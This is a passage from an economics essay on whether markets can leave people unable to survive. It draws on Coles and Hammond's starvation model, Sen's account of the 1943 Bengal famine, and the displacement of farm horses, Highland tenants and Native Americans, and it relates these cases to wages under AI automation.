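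We couldn't tell the cause from this number, so it would help to also track electricity's share of the cost of machine work. If that share climbs from about 1% towards half, energy has replaced chips as the main shortage, and machine owners are competing for something people also need. We will get an earlier hint from prices in PJM's auctions. If they fall back once companies have had time to build power stations, a delay in construction caused the recent rise. If they stay high for a decade, supply is failing to keep up with demand.

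The most useful measure of competition for land would be the rent of ordinary farmland in sunny places, far from cities and grid connections. A data centre can make one well-placed field very valuable without making food more expensive. But if rents rise across whole farming regions while crop prices and yields stay the same, somebody has found a more profitable use for the land than growing food.

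## Whether a working market can leave people without the means to live

A region can have enough food while some of its people can't afford any. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, recall that Turgot, the French government's representative in Limousin, blamed the region's famine of 1770 largely on people's lack of money and not on a shortage of grain. Economists have shown formally that people can starve even in a market without distortions such as monopolies or bad laws, so making markets work better would not always prevent starvation.

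### What the standard proof assumes

In a competitive equilibrium, prices are at levels where people don't want to buy more of any good than is offered for sale. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) gave the classic proof that such prices exist. Its first theorem assumes that every person could live on what they own without trading and still have some of every good left to sell. Arrow and Debreu called this assumption "clearly unrealistic", but they needed it, or something like it, to ensure that everyone had something to sell at a price above zero.

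Arrow and Debreu's second theorem has weaker assumptions. People must still be able to live on what they own, but they need only one thing to sell, a kind of labour that always adds to the output of something people want. Domestic service might qualify, because a servant can work without land or raw materials. Farm work might not if each worker needs a fixed amount of land, because once there are workers on all of it, one more adds nothing to the harvest. Competition for jobs then pushes the wage towards zero, but nobody will work for nothing, so no wage balances the supply of labour with the demand. Arrow and Debreu acknowledged that their proof may not cover such an economy.

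The standard theory assumes that everyone owns enough to live without trading. As in Ricardo's model, people do at least as well with trade as without it, so the theory implies that everyone survives. But few people own enough to live without trading. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested a "hard-boiled" alternative, in which people with too little to live on die at once and the theorist looks for an equilibrium among the rest. Coles and Hammond developed this alternative after finding that nobody had done so thoroughly.

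### One landowner and two landless workers

Coles and Hammond drop the assumption that everyone can live without trading and keep most of the standard theory. They treat survival as a separate good that a person either has or lacks. In their model, someone who can't afford enough food to live does no work, spends any income from their land on food, and dies.

Their main example is a farming economy, shown here with small numbers. An acre needs one full-time worker and yields 20 sacks of grain a year. A person needs 10 sacks a year to live. One person owns two acres, two people own nothing, and all three can work. Each of them stands for a large group, because the proofs require many people. The farm grows 40 sacks, enough to feed four.

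Two acres need only two workers. The owner does one job, and the two landless people compete for the other. If the wage were above 10 sacks, the one without a job would offer to work for less, but neither could live on less than 10. So the wage settles at 10, one landless person gets the job, and the other starves. The owner earns 10 sacks for working and 10 in rent on each acre, for a total of 30.

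This market has no monopoly, no tax and no idle land. The third person couldn't have grown any more grain, so saving them would mean taking food from somebody else. The outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Coles and Hammond prove the same for a much wider class of economies. They conclude that starvation of this kind isn't a market failure in any normal sense, and that Pareto efficiency alone is a poor ethical standard.

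The two landless people also can't survive by leaving the market and trading only with each other, because neither has a field. Workers in Restrepo's model can leave for a zone without AI because they need no land. In Coles and Hammond's model, such a zone would protect only a group that brought enough land with it.

The table shows how much grain each person would get under four policies.

| | Owner | Landless worker with the job | Other landless worker |
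|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30 | 10 | Starves |
| Each landless person receives half an acre | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A 75% tax on rent, shared equally | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A subsidy that pays half the price of grain | 30 | 10 | Starves |

With half an acre, a person can grow exactly the 10 sacks they need. Under the tax, by contrast, all three people survive and want to work, so three workers compete for two jobs and the wage falls to zero. The whole harvest of 40 sacks then goes to rent. The tax takes 30 of those sacks and gives 10 to each person, so everyone survives even though their work earns nothing.

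The subsidy fails because it doesn't give the jobless worker any income. Suppose grain sells for $1 a sack, and the government pays half of every purchase out of a 50% tax on wages and rent. The supply of grain hasn't changed, so the sellers' price rises to $2 and shoppers still pay $1. Wages and rents double, and the tax takes the increase. Coles and Hammond point out that this exact result depends on each acre needing a fixed amount of labour. Handing out grain would work, because the worker wouldn't need money to get it.

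If there is even less land per worker, people with small plots begin to starve too. In the extreme case, wages are zero and only people with enough land to feed themselves (half an acre in this example) survive. Tom was in a similar position once machines had taken over all the work.

Coles and Hammond's model has no machines, but one is easy to add. Suppose a machine can do a farm worker's job for 4 sacks' worth of upkeep a year. The owner replaces the hired worker and ends up with 36 sacks, and both landless people starve. The outcome is still efficient, although the farm could have fed all three people and the machine with 6 sacks to spare.

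Some people told Coles and Hammond that private charity would help the destitute if others cared enough about them. They replied that each donor would prefer somebody else to pay, so people may give too little even if they all want the poor to live. They also admit their model describes a single moment, while real starvation is gradual and often kills through disease. They believe a model that included time would lead to much the same conclusions, but they don't build one.

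An insurance market might have protected the landless. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine people buying insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. On the farm, all three people could agree in advance that whoever turned out to own the land would feed the others. Nobody can buy such a policy. Workers would have needed to buy it before AI was a real possibility, because the premium would now be very high, but few people could have described the risk in a contract that early. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see redistribution as a replacement for this missing market. This is a good argument for redistribution, but Coles and Hammond's result still holds for any market that opens after people know what they own.

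### When a hungry worker is too expensive to hire

In the farm example, the two landless workers are equally fit, and chance decides which of them gets the job. If some applicants are better fed than others, employers may have a reason to choose between them. Someone who eats too little can't do a full day's work, so an employer who cuts wages may get less work for the money. In a 1976 paper, Stiglitz studied how this affects output and inequality in a rural economy as its population grows. The results depend on how people organise farming, for example whether extended families share a farm or a large part of the population has no land.

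Dasgupta and Ray built the link between food and work into a model of a whole economy in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment* (1987) and a companion paper the year before. In their model, the people who can't find work are the ones who own least.

Suppose a farmer hires people to weed. A person who eats two bowls of rice a day can stay alive but can't work. They can weed three rows if they eat three bowls, eight rows if they eat four, and nine rows if they eat five or more. Each row is worth 0.45 bowls of rice to the farmer. A landless worker eats only what the wage buys, while a smallholder gets one more bowl from their plot. The table shows the farmer's daily gain or loss in bowls.

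| Daily wage | Hiring a landless worker | Hiring a smallholder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bowls | −2.00 | −0.65 |
| 3 bowls | −1.65 | +0.60 |
| 4 bowls | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 5 bowls | −0.95 | −0.95 |

The farmer loses money on the landless worker at every wage. If the worker offered to work for three bowls instead of four, the farmer would lose even more, because the worker would be too weak to do much. The smallholder is no stronger or more skilled on the same diet, but the farmer can profitably hire them for three bowls because the smallholder's own land supplies the fourth. Owning a little land therefore provides food and also makes the owner worth hiring.

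In this situation, the farmer's gain can offset part of the aid. If somebody gives the landless worker one bowl a day, the farmer can hire them for three and gain 0.6, so everyone else gives up a net 0.4 bowls. Keeping the same person alive without work would take two. Dasgupta and Ray find that when a country's total wealth is neither very large nor very small, some ways of sharing it more equally raise output and reduce unemployment and hunger. On Coles and Hammond's farm, by contrast, sharing the land saves lives but doesn't increase the harvest.

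These models fit economies close to famine, since most people with jobs elsewhere earn far more than they need to stay strong. Korinek and Stiglitz think automation could make the models relevant again. They write that if workers' labor became worth less than their cost of living, workers couldn't survive on the wage that would balance supply and demand. Without government support, the result would be unemployment.

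This partly supports Slatton's idea of a minimum wage set by biology. Even if a starving person accepts half a ration as pay, an employer has no reason to hire someone too weak to do the job. The limit would apply only to people with no pension or plot of land to feed them.

Cheap machines would also weaken the case for topping up wages. If a machine can weed a row for 0.1 bowls, a worker's eight rows are worth only 0.8. A person who works needs two more bowls a day than one who rests, so it would be cheaper to feed the person to rest and leave the weeding to the machine. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs may give people meaning as well as pay, so subsidising work might be worthwhile until attitudes to it change.

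### Wages and rice in Bengal

The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) gives the best-known account of how people starve when food is available. It starts from what a person owns, including their ability to work. A person's "exchange entitlement" is the range of things they could get by trading what they own or using it to produce something. They are in danger of starving when none of these options includes enough food. This can happen because a harvest fails, but also because they lose their job or food prices rise faster than their pay.

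Whether people are paid in food or money also matters. A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for part of the crop, can eat his share whatever rice costs. A labourer on a fixed money wage may earn just as much in a normal year but has to buy food at the market price.

Sen's main case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India. The official inquiry estimated 1.5 million deaths; Sen reworked its method and estimated about three million. A cyclone in October 1942, followed by heavy rain and a fungal disease, had damaged the main rice crop, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports from there. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943.

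Sen traced wages in Birbhum, a rural district, from the logbooks of a farm and a dairy. In the first two columns, December 1941 equals 100, and the last column shows his figures converted into kilograms.

| | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 0.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 0.6 kg |
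| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 0.8 kg |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 1.9 kg |

In May 1943, a day's pay bought about enough rice for one adult, with nothing left for children or for days without work. These records come from a single locality, but the official inquiry's figures for the whole province also show that the food value of farm wages fell to about a third of its earlier level. Many other people's earnings also bought less food. By the summer, a barber in Birbhum's market town of Bolpur got less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in December 1941.

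The pattern of destitution fits Sen's explanation. A survey covered 386 villages in areas chosen partly for how badly the famine had hit them. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 1.3% of peasant and sharecropper families in the survey became destitute, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers' families and 9.6% of fishermen's. In five villages in Faridpur district, the rates were 18% for peasants and sharecroppers and 52% for labourers.

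### How much rice there was

Sen's most disputed claim is that Bengal had about as much food as usual in 1943. He calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. When he included wheat and allowed generously for population growth, he found that food per person was still 9% higher than in 1941.

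The comparison with 1941 is weaker than it sounds because, on the same figures, that year's rice supply was about 16% below the five-year average, and people may have got through it by eating stored rice. No one had measured the stocks. Most members of the official inquiry guessed that about six weeks' supply was left at the start of 1943, while one thought the surplus had vanished years before. Sen answered that supply in 1942 had been very high, so the average for 1942 and 1943 was the highest two-year figure in his series. If the crop estimates are right, that makes low stocks less likely.

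In his polemical paper *Toxic Famine Research* (2020), Peter Bowbrick accuses Sen of relying on false statistics. But in *The Bengal Famine*, Bowbrick describes the official inquiry's reports as the main source for later studies, so the two sides are largely arguing over the same evidence.

The historian Cormac Ó Gráda also disagrees with part of the standard account. *The causes of the Bengal famine* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his conclusion that the main cause was a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort, and that speculation mattered less. His paper *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* takes its title from a remark made in May 1943 by H. S. Suhrawardy, a minister in Bengal, who wanted the doctrine that there was enough food preached "ad nauseam". If Ó Gráda is right, this doctrine helped to hide a real shortage. Sen thinks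 the British authorities judged the total supply roughly correctly, but made a disastrous mistake in assuming that an adequate total would prevent a famine.

The dispute over the crop estimates affects how far Bengal shows that people can starve when food is plentiful. It matters less for the question of who starved, because even a severe shortage wouldn't by itself explain why labourers' families became destitute at more than three times the rate of peasants' families. Explaining that difference still requires Sen's evidence on wages and prices, which doesn't depend on those estimates.

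### What the market did and what the government did

Rice in Bengal went to people who could pay for it. War spending, much of it financed with newly printed money, raised incomes in the army, in industry and on construction sites. People with these incomes outbid labourers whose wages had hardly risen. This could happen without anyone seizing the labourers' food or preventing them from working.

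But Bengal was far from the perfect market in Coles and Hammond's model. Provinces had banned exports of rice, so the winter crop sold for 14 rupees a maund in Bengal and about 6 in neighbouring Orissa. The authorities had removed boats from much of the river country so that Japanese forces could not use them in a possible invasion, which hurt fishermen and rural transport. Farmers and traders held back far more rice than usual after the harvest because they expected prices to keep rising. Bengal therefore shows how quickly people can lose the ability to buy food in a real market, but the claim that a perfect market can let people starve rests on Coles and Hammond's proof.

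Freer trade might have helped Bengal, though perhaps by harming poor people elsewhere. When the government of India ordered free trade in the eastern provinces in May 1943, prices in Bengal's neighbours soon rose to their legal limits, and the government abandoned the policy in July.

The authorities also failed to provide relief that was within their power. In January 1943, London turned down most of a request to ship 600,000 tons of wheat to India. Bengal's government never officially declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide food and paid work. The governor explained that he didn't have enough food for the required rations. Sen argues that relief needed a large public stock of food whatever caused the famine, so his view of the supply figures doesn't excuse the failure to obtain one.

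The authorities in Bengal could protect people from high prices when they chose to. By the end of 1942, official and employer schemes guaranteed food to over a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants. Officials gave the city priority because its industry mattered to the war. Farm labourers, whom employers could easily replace, had no such protection. In 1943 Bengal produced the largest rice crop in its history, even though so many of these labourers had died or fallen ill.

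The Bengal famine is a worrying precedent for anyone who expects governments to support people whose work has lost its value, but it is far from the only precedent. Sen credits social security, rather than high average incomes, with preventing famine in rich countries, where many people go without work for long periods. Those people can usually vote, while Bengal's labourers had no say in the London government that controlled the ships.

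Bengal's labourers also needed help for only a short time. By December 1943, a day's wage bought more than three times as much rice as in May, so a few months of relief, or even a loan, could have kept many of them alive. If machines permanently pushed wages below the cost of food, workers could never repay a loan and would need relief for life.

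## What happened to horses, tenants and native peoples when their land had a better use

Wages in Bengal recovered within months of the famine because rice became cheaper again. In three other cases, the change lasted. American farmers replaced their horses with engines, Highland landlords replaced their tenants with sheep, and settlers in North America took land from native peoples Europeans had traded with for generations. The cases differ in what the weaker party produced, the resources its upkeep tied up and who held the right to the land, so comparing them provides a rough test of the floor.

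### American horses after 1910

Olmstead and Rhode (2001) trace the decline of the American farm horse in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, and another two or three million worked in cities and mines. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. In 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, over a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, and farm animals also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture. The 1930 headcount below comes from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

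| | 1915–1920 | 1930 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million | 19.1 million | About 3 million |
| Cropland growing their feed (including feed for city animals) | 93 million acres | 65 million acres | 5 million acres |
| Animals' share of pulling power on farms | 89% | 60% | 3% |

Until about 1900, new machines had created more work for horses. The essay *learning more from horse employment history* describes how the railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because the railways needed horses to carry freight to and from the stations. Someone looking at this record in 1900 would have expected the next machine to create more work for horses too.

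Engines also took over horses' local work, starting in cities. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, reports that cars outnumbered horses in New York traffic counts by 1912, and that observers at the time calculated that cars were cheaper to own and run than horses. The number of horses kept outside farms in the United States fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

On farms, the choice between horse and tractor was closer. In *The Horse and the Tractor*, Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein (1921) compared the costs of the two using Illinois farm accounts. Keeping a work horse cost $87 to $96 a year between 1913 and 1916, and $156.58 in 1918, after the war had pushed up the price of feed. The horse worked about three hours a day on average but had to be fed whether or not it worked. A tractor cost $428.87 in 1918, about as much as keeping 2.7 horses.

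By these figures, a tractor that replaced four horses did the work of each for about $107 a year, so a farmer had no reason to pay more than that to keep a horse.

| Horses one tractor replaced | Cost of the tractor per horse replaced | Cost of keeping a horse |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (average of 100 farms) | $180 | $157 |
| 4 (the 24 farms that used their tractors best) | $107 | $157 |

On the average farm in 1918, a horse's work was still worth the cost of keeping it, but on the best-organised farms it no longer was. This comparison leaves out the farmer's own time. A tractor saved him up to 16 days of ploughing and harrowing a year, so if a day of his work was worth more than about $3.50, the tractor paid on the average farm too.

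Tractors then improved while horses stayed much the same. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn, so farmers had to keep horses for weeding and, since they had them, used them for other jobs too. A tractor that could weed between rows went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres in the 1930s let tractors do the hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

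Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders raised fewer of them once a grown horse sold for less than it cost to raise. By 1931 they were producing only about half the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep up numbers, and the average age of working animals was rising. Yudkowsky talks of horses going to glue factories, but slaughter accounted for less of the decline. Csorba's figures show that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, and less than half in every year up to 1958, though other slaughterers may have taken more. Farmers were fond of their horses, and many kept the old ones after buying a tractor.

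### Whether hay was the problem

Noah Smith has a different explanation for what happened to horses. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that the important scarce resources were urban land for stables and the human time it took to look after the animals. He rules out food because calories became cheaper over time.

There is some evidence that expensive land hurt horses in cities. Morris writes that land for stables and feed cost so much that owners saved money by working a few horses to death instead of keeping more and treating them better. A streetcar horse lasted barely two years. But in 1920 the British trade paper Commercial Motor put the weekly cost of a horse-drawn van at about £6 1s. 7d., of which the stable was only 4s. 4d., or less than 4%. Fodder took a third and the driver's wages nearly half. The paper served the motor trade, so its writers had no reason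 to understate the cost of stables. Human time mattered more for driving than for grooming, since the van covered only about 70 miles a week.

Smith's account does not fit farms well, and about nine in ten American work horses lived on farms. In the Illinois accounts, feed made up 72% of the cost of keeping a horse, care 11% and shelter 3%.

He is right that feed became cheaper, which slowed the change but did not stop it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. At 1918 costs, halving the price of feed would have cut the cost of keeping a horse from $157 to about $100. The horse would then have been cheaper than a tractor that replaced four horses, but not one that replaced five, which cost $86 for each horse replaced.

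The value of horses' work fell below the cost of keeping them because machines made that work cheap, not because anyone outbid them for their hay, as the flax growers outbid the farm hand for his plot. Farmers then used the land that had fed horses mostly to grow food for people and feed cattle, and Olmstead and Rhode think this extra land probably pushed farm prices down between the wars. The history of the horse is therefore good evidence that cheap machines can make a worker not worth feeding, but not that machines will bid up the price of food.

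What happened to horses is limited evidence about people. Horses owned nothing, couldn't refuse to work and couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many foals they had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, base their hopes on two of these differences. In a passage quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), they point out that people can own capital and can vote for policies that protect them, but add that ownership has always been very unequal. In a 2015 article on the World Economic Forum's website, DeLong asks what will become of people who own no property if their work, like that of horses, stops being worth their keep.

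The horse population recovered a little. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and related animals, nearly all used for recreation. Their owners keep them out of affection, which is a form of the goodwill that Yudkowsky doesn't expect from a superintelligence.

### Highland tenants and sheep

In the mid-eighteenth century, most families in the Scottish Highlands lived on small shares of farmland with common grazing on the hills. They grew oats and barley, and later potatoes, and sold cattle to pay rent to a landlord who was often their clan chief. Supporting these families took up the sheltered ground along the valley floors, which sheep farmers needed to bring their flocks through the winter.

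From the 1760s, sheep farmers from the south offered landlords far more than the tenants could pay. On the Glengarry estate, where sheep replaced many of the people, the total rent rose from about £700 a year in 1768 to over £4,000 in 1802. Cattle and wool prices were rising too, so sheep don't explain the whole increase. Not every landlord got rich. James Loch, who managed the huge Sutherland estate, later defended his record by telling Parliament that its owners had taken no rent out of the county between 1811 and 1833 because they had spent all of it, and more, there.

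A landlord could gain by replacing tenants with sheep even if the land then produced less. Suppose twenty families in a glen each produce £12 worth of goods a year, eat £10 of it and pay £2 in rent. The glen produces £240 and the landlord receives £40. A sheep farmer with two shepherds produces £180, but after paying the shepherds and himself he can offer £120 in rent. The landlord triples his income by replacing the families, although total output falls by a quarter. The families can't match the offer, because the extra £4 each would have to come out of their food.

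On the west coast and in the islands, landlords at first tried to keep people from leaving. Tenants gathered seaweed and burned it to make kelp, an ash used by glass and soap makers. During the wars with Napoleon, kelp sold for about £20 a ton, of which landlords paid the tenants only a few pounds. They divided the land into crofts, farms that were often too small to live on, so that tenants had to make kelp as well. They also supported an 1803 law on passenger ships that made emigration more expensive.

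After the wars, cheaper substitutes drove the price of kelp below £5 a ton. Landlords now had crowded estates and tenants who couldn't pay their rent, and some offered to pay for the tenants' passage abroad. The tenants were as strong and skilled as before. This reversal is the closest of anything in the three histories to a clean test of the floor, because the same landlords who had wanted these people for their work wanted them gone once it stopped paying.

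The tenants had little legal protection. Many believed that clan families had a right to stay on clan land in return for their loyalty and service, an idea known in Gaelic as *dùthchas*. But the courts recognised only the landlord's written title. Most small tenants held their land from year to year or with no lease at all, and a landlord could remove them with about forty days' notice before the spring term.

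The most notorious evictions took place in Sutherland between about 1807 and 1821. The estate moved families from the inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where it expected them to take up fishing. Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), put the number evicted at 15,000 and wrote that 131,000 sheep had replaced them by 1835. Later historians give lower figures, though still in the thousands. Patrick Sellar carried out evictions for the estate while renting some of the cleared land for his own sheep. He stood trial in 1816 over the death of an old woman whose house his men had burned, and the jury acquitted him.

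When blight destroyed the Highland potato crop in 1846, charities and the government prevented deaths on the scale of Ireland's. But landlords now faced the cost of feeding people who paid them nothing, and a passage to Canada cost less than years of relief. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped more than 1,500 tenants from his islands to Quebec, some of them by force, and many arrived destitute. Most evicted Highlanders survived, on poor land by the sea or by finding work in Lowland towns or overseas.

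Those who remained won legal protection in 1886. Four years earlier, crofters on Skye had withheld rent in a dispute over grazing land. They made an officer burn the eviction papers he brought, and fought the police who came to arrest the men responsible. The government set up a commission to hear their complaints, and later sent marines to the island. In 1884 Parliament gave many crofters the vote, and the following year they elected several MPs of their own. The Crofters Holdings Act of 1886 let crofters stay as long as they paid their rent and met a few other conditions. They could pass the croft on to their families, and a new commission set fair rents, which were on average roughly a quarter lower than before.

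The Act came too late for families who had already gone, and did little for people who had no croft. Parliament passed it after tenants had gained votes and learned to make trouble. By then, wool from Australia and New Zealand had also made Highland sheep less profitable, so protecting the tenants cost landlords less than it would have two generations earlier.

### Native Americans as trading partners

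Some of the families evicted from Sutherland in 1813 went to Lord Selkirk's colony at Red River, in what is now Manitoba. In 1817 Selkirk agreed to pay the Cree and Saulteaux 200 pounds of tobacco a year for the land.

Yudkowsky uses Native Americans to illustrate a limit of Ricardo's principle. Europeans could not always do better by trading with them and leaving them their land, he writes, because Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". A later essay on LessWrong went further and said that "we" had not traded much with Native Americans. A reader objected that trade had been intensive and widespread, citing furs, deerskins, land purchases, and wampum (shell beads), which was legal money for a time in Massachusetts. The essayist replied that the trade was still small compared with the theft.

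Between 1699 and 1715, Carolina exported an average of about 54,000 deerskins a year, most of them supplied by Native hunters. Native Americans were better at this work than Europeans because they knew the country and the animals better, whereas the weaker party in Ricardo's example is worse at everything.

But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was comparing two uses of the same land. A fur trader wanted the hunters to stay where they were, since the furs came from their territory, while a farmer wanted them gone. Who prevailed depended largely on what else the land could grow. The Hudson's Bay Company traded for furs across northern Canada from 1670, and for about two centuries it had little reason to remove the people who supplied them, because few settlers wanted to farm there. In the American South, cotton plantations made the hunting grounds far more valuable than deerskins ever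 had. This is roughly the pattern the floor predicts, although cold and distance also made the northern land harder to seize.

Trade sometimes helped settlers get the land. In a private 1803 letter, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed. Two years later, the Choctaw gave up more than 4 million acres for about $50,000, and nearly all the money went to merchants they owed. The law also kept land prices low. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations could sell their land only to the government, so they could not look for a better offer.

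Productivity and legal argument did little to protect the Cherokee from a stronger neighbour that wanted their land. By the 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned slaves who grew cotton. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their territory. After prospectors found gold there, Georgia claimed the land and gave it to white settlers by lottery. It also barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but nobody enforced the ruling.

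A small group of Cherokees then signed a treaty giving up the land. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 people to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died. Like the farm hand who doubled his output, the Cherokee were still worth robbing, because Georgia's settlers wanted their land and had no use for their work.

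### What kept people on their land

Legal rights helped when someone with power was willing to enforce them. The rights crofters gained in 1886 were weaker on paper than the Cherokee treaties, since a crofter remained a tenant. But sheriffs and courts upheld the crofters' rights, while the federal government helped to break the treaties.

The right to sell could also be dangerous. From 1887 the United States divided much of the land that tribes held in common into individual plots. It opened the rest of that land to settlers and, after a time, let individual owners sell their plots. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. This supports Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestion to limit people's sales of land to AI. But a legislature could later lift such limits, and Congress didn't need the owners' consent to open tribal land to buyers.

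The evidence on political voice is weaker, though it points the same way. The crofters got their Act two years after they got the vote. The Cherokee persuaded the Supreme Court and came within one vote of winning in the Senate, but they could not vote out anyone who ignored them. However, the crofters had also withheld rent, and Irish tenants had won similar rights in 1881, so this single case can't show how much the vote contributed.

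Native resistance worked as long as overcoming it cost more than the land was worth. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, in *Raid or Trade?* (1994), argue that settlers tended to negotiate when they had to do the fighting themselves, and that fighting became more common once a standing army could do it for them. The Lakota, on the northern plains, won a war in 1868. The army abandoned three forts, and a treaty guaranteed the Lakota the Black Hills. In 1874 an army expedition found gold there. Congress refused to fund the food rations the Lakota had come to depend on unless they gave up the hills, and the government took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of over $100 million for the taking, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land.

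Between 1868 and 1877, the Lakota's land became more valuable and the government gained more control over their food, though their title to the land and their courage had not changed. A weaker party that depends on a stronger one for its upkeep can lose its land even if it could still inflict serious losses in a fight.

Three cases can't show how often this happens. People who argue about AI choose horses and Native Americans because those stories ended badly, and they overlook the many smallholders who still farm beside richer neighbours. Each case also had causes besides the weaker party costing more to keep alive than it could offer in trade. European diseases killed a large part of the Native population and made the survivors easier to defeat, and many settlers thought of Native people as savages with no right to the land. The Highland landlords might have acted differently if they had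 been less deeply in debt.

The cases help show what the outcome depends on. Legal ownership, skill and a long history of profitable trade each failed to protect the weaker party in at least one case. Most evicted Highlanders survived because their work was still worth more than their upkeep in other places, such as Glasgow factories and Canadian farms. Horses had no such places to go because engines replaced them in the towns before replacing them on the farms.
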